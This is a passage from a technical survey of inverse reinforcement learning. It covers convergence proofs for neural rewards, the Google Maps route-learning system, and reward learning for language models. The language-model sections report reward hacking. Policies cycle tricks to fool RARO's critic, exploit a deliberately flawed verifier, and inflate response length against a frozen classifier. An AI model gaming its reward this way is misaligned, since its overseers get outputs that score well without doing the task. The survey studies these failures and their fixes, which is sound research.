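| HyPE, HyPER | Practice, plus a learned model for HyPER | Policy | Not tested |
| IQ-Learn | Practice or recordings | Policy, and a reward tied to the dynamics | −1 |
| LFIRL | Recordings of the expert and a reference policy | Reward | Not tested |

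LFIRL's rewards had the best average correlation, but Chen and colleagues evaluated each one in the environment where it was learned. For reuse under new dynamics, ML-IRL's state-only reward has the best measured result in the table, reaching 59% of what the true reward achieves. However, ML-IRL had the longest running times in Chen and colleagues' comparison.

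## Convergence guarantees for neural rewards

An algorithm that scores well on a few simulated robots may still fail on another task. A convergence proof can help, but these proofs guarantee very different things. Some show that the algorithm reaches a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. Others show that it reaches a global optimum, the best value of the objective that any weights can achieve. A proof that it recovers the expert's reward would be stronger still.

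The cyclist's one-unit network shows the difference. From a bad initialisation, gradient descent stopped at a weight of −2, a stationary point that gets one of her four trips wrong. Every weight of 2 or more satisfies all the margins and is therefore a global optimum. Her true reward might correspond to a weight of 2 or 20, or it might be a different function that also gives a small reward for descents. A proof of global optimality would rule out −2, but it would not show which of the other candidates is her true reward.

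The 2022 analysis of ML-IRL guaranteed only a stationary point for nonlinear rewards. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues set out to prove global optimality for a neural reward. (Ruijia Zhang leads this paper. Yufeng Zhang leads the 2020 paper on GAIL discussed below.)

### Why width helps

The proof concerns overparameterised networks, which are so wide that they behave almost linearly near their starting weights. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning with Neural Networks*, use the standard form of such a network:

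$$r_\theta(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^m b_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\theta_j\cdot x).$$

Here $x$ describes a state-action pair and $m$ is the width, the number of hidden units. Each $b_j$ is set to 1 or −1 at random. Training changes only the weights $\theta_j$, which start as random vectors with a typical length of about 1.

A hidden unit is linear in its weights $\theta_j$ until $\theta_j\cdot x$ changes sign. If training moves the full weight vector by a distance $B$, spread evenly over $m$ hidden units, each unit's weights move by only $B/\sqrt m$. For example, suppose the only input is the slope of the road, $m$ is 10,000 and $B$ is 1. Each weight then moves by 0.01, and only about 80 of the 10,000 start close enough to zero to change sign. The reward stays linear in the rest, and their small changes can still add up to a change of about 0.5 in the reward for a climb. The network therefore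 behaves almost like a linear reward with 10,000 fixed random features.

For a fixed policy, the objective of maximum-entropy IRL is linear in the reward values, so it is almost linear in these weights too. Let $L(\theta,\pi)$ be the expert's return minus the learner's return and entropy. Zhang and colleagues state that for any two settings of the weights,

$$L(\theta',\pi)-L(\theta,\pi)\ \le\ \nabla_\theta L(\theta,\pi)\cdot(\theta'-\theta)+O(m^{-1/2}).$$

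A concave function satisfies this inequality without the last term. If the gradient is zero at $\theta$, changing the weights while holding the policy fixed can improve the objective by at most the error term.

Global optimality then takes one more line. The log-likelihood of the demonstrations is $\min_\pi L(\theta,\pi)$, up to a constant. Suppose training stops at a stationary point $\tilde\theta$, and let $\tilde\pi$ be the best policy for that reward. For any other weights $\theta$,

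$$\min_\pi L(\theta,\pi)\ \le\ L(\theta,\tilde\pi)\ \le\ L(\tilde\theta,\tilde\pi)+O(m^{-1/2})\ =\ \min_\pi L(\tilde\theta,\pi)+O(m^{-1/2}).$$

So no reward that the network can represent fits the demonstrations much better than the one at $\tilde\theta$.

### The algorithm and its rate

The algorithm also has to reach a stationary point. It follows the same loop as ML-IRL, with a second wide network for the soft Q-values, and updates each network once per iteration for $K$ iterations.

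The step size is proportional to $K^{-3/4}$ for the Q-network and $K^{-1/8}$ for the reward network, where $K$ is the number of iterations. Apart from errors that depend on the network width, the average policy error and the average squared gradient then shrink at the rate $K^{-1/8}$, so reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $\varepsilon^{-8}$ iterations. Halving the error takes 256 times as many iterations, compared with four times as many in the 2022 analysis.

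Zhang and colleagues also analyse a nested version, which makes more and more Q-updates between reward updates. It needs only about $\varepsilon^{-4}$ reward updates, but its Q-updates total about $\varepsilon^{-8}$, the same order as in the single loop. According to these bounds, the single loop does not reduce the work of learning Q-values.

The published proof of the single-loop rate has a gap. It assumes that when an update brings the Q-network's weights closer to their target, the squared distance falls by no more than the squared length of the update. But an update of length 1 can reduce the distance from 10 to 9, which reduces the squared distance by 19. The rate may still be correct, but this proof does not establish it. The proof for the nested version does not use this step.

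### A problem with the scaling

A more serious question is the factor in front of the network, which is $1/m$ in the main text of the 2025 paper but $1/\sqrt m$ in the standard form and in two definitions in the paper's appendix. With $1/m$, if inputs have length at most 1, moving the weights by a distance $B$ changes the reward by at most $B/\sqrt m$. In the example above, the reward for a climb can then change by only 0.005 instead of 0.5.

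The possible change in the reward is of the same order as the error term in the concavity result, so any function with slopes this small satisfies the inequality, whether or not it is close to concave. A wider network doesn't help, because the possible change and the error shrink together. Moving the weights further doesn't help either, because the constant hidden in $O(m^{-1/2})$ grows with the distance. The proof bounds the gap between the network and its linear version by adding the steepest slopes of the two, so it never uses the fact that few units change sign.

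The paper's result on demonstrations points to the same problem. The number of demonstrations it requires is

$$\frac{2}{\varepsilon^2m^2(1-\gamma)^2}\ln\frac2\delta.$$

For $\gamma=0.9$, an error of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the bound is 18 demonstrations at width 64 and less than a tenth of one at width 1,000. Since a method cannot learn someone's preferences without data, the bound can be this low only because all the rewards near the starting weights are almost the same and so explain the expert about equally well.

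If $1/m$ is what the authors intended, the global optimality result says very little. If they meant $1/\sqrt m$, the network can represent useful rewards at any width, but the proof needs a different error bound. The 2020 GAIL paper has one. About $B\sqrt m$ units can change sign, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality their total effect on the reward is at most about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\cdot\sqrt{B\sqrt m}\cdot B = B^{3/2}m^{-1/4}.$$

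With this bound, global optimality would still hold approximately for very wide networks, but reducing the error tenfold would take 10,000 times as many units instead of 100 times.

### The experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on four robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. They gave each learner one demonstration, and the table shows returns averaged over three runs from different random starts.

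| Method | Hopper | Half-Cheetah | Walker | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 21 | −2 | −14 | 760 |
| GAIL | 2,758 | 3,255 | 1,023 | 1,108 |
| f-IRL | 2,994 | 4,650 | 4,483 | 4,854 |
| IQ-Learn | 3,546* | 5,043 | 5,134* | 4,363* |
| Single-loop method | 3,263 | 5,075 | 5,182 | 4,920 |
| Expert | 3,593 | 5,098 | 5,344 | 5,926 |

The single-loop method had the highest score on three of the four robots and reached between 83% and 99.5% of the expert's return. Asterisks mark scores copied from IQ-Learn's own paper, which may not be comparable, as in the 2022 tests. The text of the 2025 paper names Half-Cheetah as the task with a copied score, but the asterisks in its table are on the other three. On Half-Cheetah, the single-loop method led IQ-Learn by 31 points, but its own scores had a standard deviation of 250.

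These results support the method more than the theorem. The reward network had two hidden layers of 64 units, whereas the theorem covers one very wide layer. With $B=1$ and width 64, the $m^{-1/4}$ term in the bound is 0.35 before multiplying by any constants. The program also ran 10 practice episodes between reward updates, so it falls between a single loop and a nested one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their theory requires a sufficiently wide network and leave finite widths to future work.

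### Guarantees for adversarial methods

*On Computation and Generalization of Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) proves that, in adversarial imitation, alternating gradient steps on the policy and the reward reach a stationary point. The policy can be a neural network if its action probabilities change smoothly with its weights, but the reward must be linear in fixed features. A quadratic penalty on the reward weights ensures that each policy has exactly one worst-case reward. The squared gradient falls below $\varepsilon$ after about $1/\varepsilon$ iterations, each using a batch of about $1/\varepsilon$ samples.

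A greedy version of the algorithm jumps straight to the worst reward in each iteration. Its convergence proof assumes an oracle, a subroutine that returns the worst reward's weights correctly on average. This is easy for a linear reward, because the penalty makes those weights proportional to the difference between the expert's and the learner's feature expectations, which can be estimated from sampled trips. For a neural reward, the oracle would have to solve a non-convex problem.

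Chen and colleagues cover neural rewards in a separate result about the number of demonstrations. If no layer stretches its input, the error from limited data is proportional to the network's width and the square root of its depth, and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of recorded steps, ignoring logarithms. Doubling the width therefore requires about four times as much data to keep the same error. This need for data conflicts with making the network very wide so that training succeeds. A bound that depends on how far the weights move instead of how many there are might avoid the conflict. The result also assumes that someone has already found a nearly optimal policy for the recorded data.

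Chen and colleagues' convergence theorem describes a reward network whose first two layers stay at their random starting weights. In experiments on three control tasks, they compared this network with a fully trained one. The fully trained network did slightly better, but its training tended to be unstable and took longer to converge.

Zhang and colleagues prove convergence for neural GAIL when the reward, the policy and the Q-function are all wide two-layer networks. Each iteration updates the policy once and the reward once. After $T$ iterations the algorithm returns a mixture of all its policies, as Abbeel and Ng's method did. The proof bounds how far the mixture's expected return can fall below the expert's under any reward network whose weights are near their starting values. This gap shrinks at the rate $1/\sqrt T$, apart from a bias caused by the penalty on the reward. The guarantee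 for the policy is global and does not require the final reward to resemble the expert's.

The proof needs no oracle for a non-convex problem, because gradient updates train the Q-network and a least-squares problem gives the direction of each policy step. But the required network width grows like $T^6$, where $T$ is the number of iterations, because linearisation errors accumulate. Even with all constants set to 1, 100 iterations would need $10^{12}$ hidden units, and the theorem requires at least as many Q-updates in every iteration. The rate shows that neural GAIL can converge in principle, but it cannot guide the choice of a network for a real robot.

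The theorem also assumes that the ratio of the expert's state visits to the learner's stays bounded throughout training, so the learner's policies always visit the expert's states reasonably often. This assumption removes much of the exploration problem that FILTER and HyPE try to solve.

*Provably and Practically Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning with General Function Approximation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces an algorithm called OPT-AIL. It chooses rewards by online learning and fits Q-values with an optimism bonus, which leads the learner to explore parts of the environment it knows little about. Xu, Zhang and colleagues prove that OPT-AIL comes close to the expert's performance after a polynomial number of demonstrations and interactions, provided the function class is rich enough to represent the values involved but not too complex to explore. The proof also assumes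 that the algorithm can approximately solve two optimisation problems, one for the reward and one for the Q-values, and the errors in those solutions add to the final bound. With neural networks both problems are non-convex, and the theorem does not show that gradient descent can solve them.

In *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025) aim to provide formal guarantees for non-adversarial methods. They write that recent methods of this kind train more stably than adversarial ones but have lacked such guarantees.

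### How hard the general problem is

None of these proofs shows that gradient training finds a global solution for GAIL with ordinary networks. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2021), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, give a reason to doubt that any proof could cover all such games. They consider smooth objectives that are neither convex for the minimising player nor concave for the maximising player, with linear constraints that link the two players' choices, and prove that finding even an approximate local solution, where neither player can gain much by a small move, is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of problems, such as computing a Nash equilibrium, that always have a solution but have no known fast general algorithm.

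They also prove, without relying on any unproved conjecture, that an algorithm that can only query values and gradients of the objective needs exponentially many queries in the worst case. Ordinary minimisation is much easier in this respect, since gradient descent finds an approximate stationary point of a smooth function, even a non-convex one, in a number of steps polynomial in the desired precision.

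This result relied on linked constraints, which limited what it implied for GAIL, where the bounds on the discriminator's weights do not depend on the policy's weights. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (2025) proves PPAD-hardness when each player has separate constraints, even if these only keep each variable between fixed bounds, as weight clipping does for a discriminator's weights.

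A hardness proof shows only that no fast algorithm can solve every problem in a class, assuming that PPAD-complete problems have no fast algorithm. Such proofs construct objectives that encode hard problems, and IRL objectives have much more structure. With linear rewards and a small MDP, for example, the game can be written as a single linear program. The neural GAIL proof covers another tractable case.

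If the policy network can represent the expert's policy, imitation has a known solution, because that policy has a return gap of zero under every reward. With unlimited demonstrations, a learner could therefore solve the game by copying the expert's actions, without searching for an equilibrium. The difficulty in practice comes from having few demonstrations, which the hardness results do not address.

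The self-driving planner also faced an NP-hard search, but random samples worked well on recorded drives. Given the hardness results, nobody should expect a guarantee for every network and every task. Experiments are needed to measure how often training fails on typical IRL problems. The instability that users report could also come from noisy gradients or poor exploration.

### Why a global optimum still leaves several rewards

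Even a perfect optimiser would not necessarily find the expert's reward, because different rewards can have the same likelihood, as with the commuter's charges per minute and per stop. The final result of Zhang and colleagues is that, with enough demonstrations, the learned reward explains the expert's behaviour almost as well as the true reward does. They describe this as recovering the true reward, but the two rewards could still differ.

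The result also assumes that the true reward of some action is known. If this means one action in every state, it is the anchor-action assumption, which determines the reward of a maximum-entropy expert whose policy is known exactly. If it means a single state-action pair, many rewards still fit that policy.

The feasible reward set is the set of all rewards consistent with the expert's behaviour. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, point out that this set is unbounded under three common models of the expert, even if the observer knows the expert's policy exactly. They ask how a learner should then act in a new environment.

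Suppose the commuter always takes the ring road, and each charge is between 0 and 1. Charges of 1 per minute and 0.6 per stop are feasible, and so are charges of 0 per minute and 1 per stop. In a new city, one route takes 10 minutes with 7 stops and another takes 14 minutes with 2 stops. The 10-minute route has the lower total charge under the first pair, and the 14-minute route has the lower total under the second, so the demonstrations alone do not determine which route she would want.

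Lazzati and Metelli distinguish three ways to decide. Most IRL methods return any one feasible reward, which works if it happens to be close to the true one. A cautious method chooses the policy whose worst shortfall over all feasible rewards is smallest, but this is generally hard to compute and can be too conservative. Their own method minimises the average shortfall. Because the return is linear in the reward values,

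$$\operatorname*{avg}_r\Big[\max_{\pi'}J_r(\pi')-J_r(\pi)\Big]=\operatorname*{avg}_r\Big[\max_{\pi'}J_r(\pi')\Big]-J_{\bar r}(\pi),$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward, or centroid. The first term on the right does not depend on the learner's policy, so the learner only has to plan once, with $\bar r$. In the example, the average feasible charges are about 0.43 per minute and 0.62 per stop, and the learner takes the 14-minute route.

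The average depends on how much weight each reward gets. If all charges between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the ring road is the better route for 71% of them, so this apparently neutral choice favours one behaviour before the commuter has made any trips. Lazzati and Metelli show that the usual uniform distribution over rewards has the same bias, and they design distributions that avoid it. Their formulas are for finite MDPs with a separate reward for every state-action pair, and a neural network of fixed size may be unable to represent the average.

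More demonstrators can narrow the feasible set. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, each demonstrator has a stated limit on how far her return can fall below the optimal return. Each limit becomes a set of linear constraints, and the method keeps the rewards that satisfy all of them. If the limits are correct, adding a demonstrator never removes the true reward.

The paper also shows that a new demonstrator is certain to remove something if her limit is smaller than the share of her time she spends on new state-action pairs, divided by the number of pairs already seen. If earlier demonstrators covered 50 pairs and she spends 20% of her time on new ones, her limit has to be below 0.004. This is less strict than it sounds, because the rewards are scaled to add up to 1 over all state-action pairs.

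That scaling excludes the all-zero reward but not a constant reward, which is equally uninformative. Adding demonstrators cannot rule out a constant reward either, so the method needs another criterion to avoid returning one.

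## Results at large scale in route planning and language models

The convergence proofs give little guidance about the largest problems people have applied IRL to. Google has learned a reward for routes on a world map, where a planner can find the best route exactly but must search a network of hundreds of millions of states. Several groups have learned rewards for language models, where exact planning is impossible and a learner must generate text to evaluate its policy.

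### A reward for the world's roads

Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, used 110 million recorded trips to learn which routes people prefer. Their MDP has 200 million states, one for each road segment, and the actions are turns from one segment onto the next. The average car trip was 9.7 km long and passed through about 100 segments.

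Barnes and colleagues needed a reward and not just a policy, because every destination creates a new task. A table of policies would need an entry for every combination of position, turn and destination, while a table of rewards needs one only for each position and turn. Google can compute these rewards once, store them, and answer each request with a fast search for the best route. The researchers therefore ruled out methods such as GAIL and IQ-Learn, which would have to learn a policy or Q-values that depend on the destination.

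The whole map would not fit in the processors' fast memory even for one gradient step, so the researchers divided it into regions and trained a separate reward for each in parallel. They also shrank the road network by merging any segment that has only one exit into the next segment. They split the busiest junctions into several simpler ones, because a table with room for the busiest junction wastes memory on all the others. In one test, these changes removed about a third of the states and made training 2.7 times as fast, with almost no effect on route quality. Merging is exact for a linear reward, because the total reward of two segments is the reward of their summed features, but it is only approximate for a neural reward.

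### A planner that looks ten steps ahead

Maximum-entropy IRL adds up the weights of all possible routes. A road map has infinitely many, since a driver can go round in circles, so the total may be infinite. Suppose a driver can circle either of two blocks before continuing, and each lap has a reward of $-c$. There are $2^n$ ways to drive $n$ laps, and each has a weight of $e^{-nc}$ relative to driving straight on. The sum of these weights is finite only if $c$ is greater than $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Barnes and colleagues prove a general version of this condition. In practice, their loss jumped when rewards came close to zero, and they had to choose initial parameters, learning rates and stopping rules carefully. Maximum Margin Planning avoids the problem because it uses only the best route.

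The paper's own method, receding horizon inverse planning (RHIP), combines the two planners. It starts with the return of the best route from each state to the destination, which a standard shortest-path algorithm finds quickly. It then applies the soft value iteration update $H$ times. The modelled driver chooses turns at random for $H$ steps, favouring the better ones, and then follows the best route to the destination. With $H=0$, RHIP is Maximum Margin Planning, if the reward includes the loss. With $H=1$, it is Bayesian IRL, an earlier method in which the driver judges each turn by the best route that starts with it. With unlimited $H$, it is maximum-entropy IRL.

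The best setting was $H=10$, which trained 70% faster than maximum-entropy IRL and gave slightly more accurate routes. The gain in accuracy was only 0.2 percentage points for cars (p = 0.051), so the faster training is the stronger argument for RHIP. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may plan in a similar way, considering many options nearby and making rough assumptions about the rest.

### Linear and neural rewards on the same roads

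They compared three kinds of reward. The linear reward had 3,900 weights across all regions. The neural reward had 144,000, in small networks with two hidden layers of 18 units. The third had 360 million parameters, one for every link between road segments, with a penalty that kept most of them at zero. All three started from travel times and penalties that engineers had tuned by hand. The table shows the percentage of car trips in nine test cities for which the best route under the learned reward matched the driver's route exactly.

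| Method | Linear | Neural | One value per link | Neural plus one value per link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum Margin Planning | 42.4 | 42.4 | 48.5 | 46.8 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 45.2 | 45.4 | 49.2 | 50.1 |
| RHIP | 45.5 | 46.3 | 49.3 | 50.3 |

The engineers' costs alone scored 42.7%. With RHIP, replacing the linear reward with a neural one raised the score by less than one point, while adding a value for each link raised it by almost four. A reward with one value per link is linear in its parameters, like Ng and Russell's table of rewards, so more than 99.9% of the parameters in the largest model belong to its linear part. Gradient descent optimised 360 million parameters without trouble, which suggests that the number of parameters was not the main obstacle.

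With RHIP, adding the network to the per-link values improved the result by another point. The comparison does not include a linear reward combined with per-link values, so it is unclear how much of this gain required a nonlinear reward. With margin planning, adding the network made the routes worse.

The values for individual links often correct mistakes in the map. In Nottingham, for example, the map marked a road as private because it had a gate, but the gate was never closed, so the model learned a large positive correction for that road. Such corrections are useless in another city, but they could improve the test results because the test used later trips on the same roads.

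The worldwide model used RHIP with the network and the values per link. Training took 1.4 years of GPU time, or about five days on 100 GPUs. The model raised exact matches for cars from 42.8% with the engineers' costs to 49.6%. For mopeds and scooters, which were tested only on data from some of the nine cities, the same kind of model raised exact matches from 44.8% to 55.6%.

Barnes and colleagues report that Google Maps has applied the method at large scale, but all their figures come from recorded trips. The drivers had navigation switched on, so some trips may reflect the app's earlier suggestions rather than the drivers' own preferences.

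The researchers rejected a design that needed less computation but chose only from the five or so routes Google Maps already suggests, because the driver's actual route was often not among them. Of the methods they tested, margin planning needed the least computation and was usually the least accurate. They attribute its lower accuracy to noise in real behaviour, which a probabilistic model can handle.

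### Text as a decision process

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the text so far, including the user's request, and the action is the next token. The transitions are known and deterministic because each action adds a token to the text. A program can therefore restart from any point in a demonstration. FILTER needed a special simulator to do this.

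A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows more than $10^{89}$ texts of just 20 tokens, so a planner cannot sweep over every state as it can on a road map. Instead, the language model serves as the policy, and reinforcement learning improves it using responses it generates. Generating them is slow because each token depends on the ones before it.

The usual alternative is supervised fine-tuning, a form of behaviour cloning that trains the model to predict each token of a demonstration from the tokens before it. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), an overview of the mathematics, repeats the standard objection that a cloned policy's shortfall relative to the demonstrator can grow with the square of the horizon, because early errors lead to text unlike any in the demonstrations.

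### Fine-tuning with a penalty on the reward

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adapted IQ-Learn so that it needs no generated text. (Markus Wulfmeier also led the 2015 work on grids.) Their version minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\lambda\big(v(s)+\log\pi(a\mid s)-\gamma v(s')\big)^2-\log\pi(a\mid s)\Big].$$

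The last term is the supervised fine-tuning loss. The term in round brackets is the reward implied by the policy and its value function $v$, so $\lambda$ controls a penalty on large rewards. With $\lambda=0$, the method is ordinary fine-tuning.

On language models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters, the method did as well as or slightly better than supervised fine-tuning on summaries, school mathematics and translation, and its responses were more varied. For English-to-German translation, the setting that did best on development data raised the test score from 32.3 to 34.6 BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation.

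On the largest T5 model, one update took 1.03 seconds with supervised fine-tuning and 1.36 seconds with the new method. Generating a batch of text took another 1.82 seconds, so a method that generates text for every update would take about three times as long as supervised fine-tuning. In this setting, training on generated text made the output more varied but hardly more accurate. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest that this is because a model cannot delete a wrong token, so training on its own text teaches it less about recovering from mistakes.

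Generated text did affect the learned reward. When it made up a tenth of the data, the reward had a rank correlation of 0.64 with a standard score for summaries and 0.43 with BLEU, compared with about zero for supervised fine-tuning. For mathematics the correlation was only 0.17, perhaps because the score depends only on the final number.

GAIL was much harder to train. It worked on the T5 models only if training started from a fine-tuned model, and it was very hard to stabilise on PaLM 2, another family of language models. A language model can end its response at any point, so it learns to stop immediately if rewards are negative. With positive rewards, it often wrote until it reached the length limit, and the quality of its summaries fell. Walking robots showed the same bias when they could end an episode by falling over.

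### A critic that compares answers

Newer work generates text throughout training. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, wanted models to reason before answering, using demonstrations that contain only the answers. Supervised fine-tuning would have to add up the probabilities of every line of reasoning that could lead to the expert's answer, which is impractical. They start instead from reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For a question $q$, the best policy under a reward $r$ is

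$$\pi^*(a\mid q)=\frac{1}{Z(q)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid q)\,e^{r(a,q)/\beta},$$

where $a$ is an answer and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. This is the maximum-entropy model with a reference policy added, and its likelihood gradient is again an average over the expert's answers minus an average over the model's.

In the resulting system, called RARO, one language model acts as both policy and critic. The policy writes an answer, and the critic is given both that answer and the expert's and must identify the expert's or declare a tie. In the mathematics tasks, the critic receives a reward of 1 for a correct choice and 0.55 for a tie. Guessing would yield only 0.5 on average, so a critic that cannot distinguish the answers should declare a tie. The policy receives 1 if the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's and 0.6 for a tie. The derivation covers only a critic that judges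 one answer at a time. Cai and colleagues switched to pairwise comparison because it made training more stable.

The trained models were Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on Countdown, a number puzzle, and DeepMath, a collection of mathematics problems. For poetry, it shows how often another model, GPT-5, preferred the trained model's poem to the expert's. DPO trains on pairs of answers, with the expert's answer as the better one. A verifier is a program that checks answers.

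| Training | Countdown (1.5B) | DeepMath (7B) | Poetry (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 44.2 | 1.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.7 | 42.3 | 5.9 |
| DPO, best of three rounds | 40.4 | 36.9 | 5.1 |
| RARO | 54.4 | 57.5 | 25.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with a verifier | 57.7 | 66.2 | Not possible |

RARO performed almost as well as training with a verifier on the puzzles, but not on the harder mathematics. The comparison with supervised fine-tuning favours RARO somewhat, because Cai and colleagues removed DeepMath's worked solutions. Part of RARO's success in mathematics may also come from showing the critic the expert's answer. If the model's answer is the same number, the critic can return a tie without checking either answer.

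RARO used 32 H100 GPUs for the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 8 for supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Each step took 15 to 32% longer than a step with a verifier, and RARO needed more steps because the critic had to learn too.

The policy also learned to exploit the critic by cycling through a set of tricks, returning to old ones when the critic no longer detected them. Mixing answers from all earlier rounds into the critic's training prevented this. Without these old answers, training oscillated sharply after about 300 steps and then collapsed. The accuracy of the smallest model on DeepMath fell from 41.3% to 35.4%. Even with the full method, the rewards still oscillated on poetry.

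### Style and correctness

*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) uses demonstrations to teach what a verifier cannot check. Its method, VARL, multiplies the verifier's reward of 1 or 0 by a discriminator's estimate of the probability that a person wrote the response. A wrong answer therefore gets no reward, even if it looks human-written.

In one test, VARL trained a 7-billion-parameter model to fix bugs, using 22,000 human repairs as demonstrations. Accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, and the edits stayed about as small as people's. Training with the verifier alone reached similar accuracy, but the model tended to rewrite the whole program. Training with the discriminator alone produced small edits but did not improve accuracy, so the demonstrations improved only the style of the repairs here. RARO's critic provided a signal about correctness, possibly because it reasons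 before giving a verdict. When Cai and colleagues removed that reasoning, the critic returned a tie every time.

A learned reward can also protect against errors in a hand-written one. Damani and colleagues tested this on a puzzle with a deliberately flawed verifier. A model trained on the verifier alone learned to exploit the flaw. With VARL, true accuracy rose from 20% to 60% and the model exploited the flaw little. But they warn that a discriminator given raw text may pick up on length or formatting and destabilise training, so they sometimes give it summaries instead.

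### The return of feature matching

Two systems from 2026 go back to linear rewards over fixed features. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, take the features $\phi$ from the inner layers of a frozen copy of the language model. They minimise the squared distance between the average features of the model's continuations and those of the real text. The reward for a continuation $\hat y$, when the real one is $y$, is

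$$r(\hat y)=2\,\phi(\hat y)\cdot\big(\phi(y)-\mathbb{E}_{\tilde y}[\phi(\tilde y)]\big),$$

where the average is over the model's own continuations $\tilde y$. The weights point from the learner's features to the expert's, as in Abbeel and Ng's projection method. They come from a subtraction, so there is no reward network to train and no discriminator to stabilise.

The method generated only eight tokens at a time during training, which reduced the computation needed for generation. On programming and translation tasks, it beat supervised fine-tuning and roughly matched reinforcement learning with a verifier. The programming tests used a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

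*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) describes each response with eight numbers: scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, five topic proportions, and length. A simple classifier learns to separate the expert's responses from the model's using these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products, 44 features in all. Fitting the classifier is a convex problem. Its best weights are all zero exactly when the two sets of responses have the same average features, so the method, PARED, is a form of feature matching that uses a classifier.

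A 3-billion-parameter model was trained on 4,000 responses written by GPT-5.1, and another model compared its responses with those of the original model. Excluding ties, supervised fine-tuning won 79.0% of comparisons, and adding PARED raised this to 85.8%. PARED without prior fine-tuning won 72.1%. On a Gemma model, PARED after fine-tuning won 61.8%, while simply maximising the helpfulness and harmlessness scores won 75.9%.

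The eight features also make it easy to see how a learner exploits the reward. When Wiliński and colleagues fitted the classifier once and froze it, the classifier gave a positive weight to length. The model's average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, compared with 532 for the expert. By the end, the classifier scored the expert's response above the model's only about 8% of the time. The table shows the percentage of comparisons won after supervised fine-tuning.

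| Classifier | With length as a feature | Without length |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted once | 58.1 | 83.7 |
| Refitted during training | 85.8 | 84.6 |

Refitting works for the same reason as adding violated constraints in margin planning, because both use the learner's latest behaviour to correct the reward. Removing the faulty feature worked almost as well, but someone has to identify it first, which would be much harder with a neural reward.

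Explicit margins are rarer. *Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) requires the expert's total reward to exceed that of every other policy by at least 1. It uses this maximum-margin method to infer the reward that trained language models had learned to optimise. Wiliński and colleagues note that the inferred reward was a neural network and that Joselowitz and colleagues also used it to fine-tune other policies. RARO, VARL and PARED have no margin constraint, but they penalise the policy for moving away from a reference model, which acts as a soft constraint on behaviour rather than on the reward.

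### Rewards from pairwise preferences

The more common way to learn a reward for a language model is to ask people which of two responses they prefer. Developers usually fit the reward with the smooth hinge loss that T-REX uses for ranked demonstrations, treating the preferred response as the higher-ranked one. Both responses are already in the data, so fitting the reward doesn't require running a planner or generating new text.

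The formula for the best policy shows why demonstrations are harder to use. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(a,q)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid q)}+\beta\log Z(q).$$

The likelihood of a single demonstration depends on $Z(q)$, a total over all possible answers. A comparison depends only on the difference between the rewards of two answers. Since both answers are to the same question, $Z(q)$ cancels. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) substitutes the remaining terms into the same loss and trains the policy without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning stage.

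Preference training instead needs comparisons, which Cai and colleagues describe as often slow and expensive to collect. With a separate reward model, a developer still has to solve the inner problem once, after fitting the reward. The comparisons also have to cover the kinds of response that the trained policy will produce. Otherwise, the policy can exploit the reward's errors, much as happened with PARED's frozen classifier.

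In Wiliński and colleagues' tests, DPO after supervised fine-tuning won 82.0% of comparisons and PARED won 85.8%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Without supervised fine-tuning first, DPO won only 46.9%. Repeating DPO with preference pairs built from the model's new answers did not reliably help. When Cai and colleagues did this on Countdown, accuracy fell from 40.4% after the first round to 32.5% after the second.

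Both groups made their pairs by treating the expert's response as better than the model's, without asking anyone to compare the two. Their results show that RARO and PARED can learn more from demonstrations than DPO does, but not how either would compare with a reward model trained on human judgements. Such judgements can show which of two flawed responses is worse, information that a set of good demonstrations does not contain.
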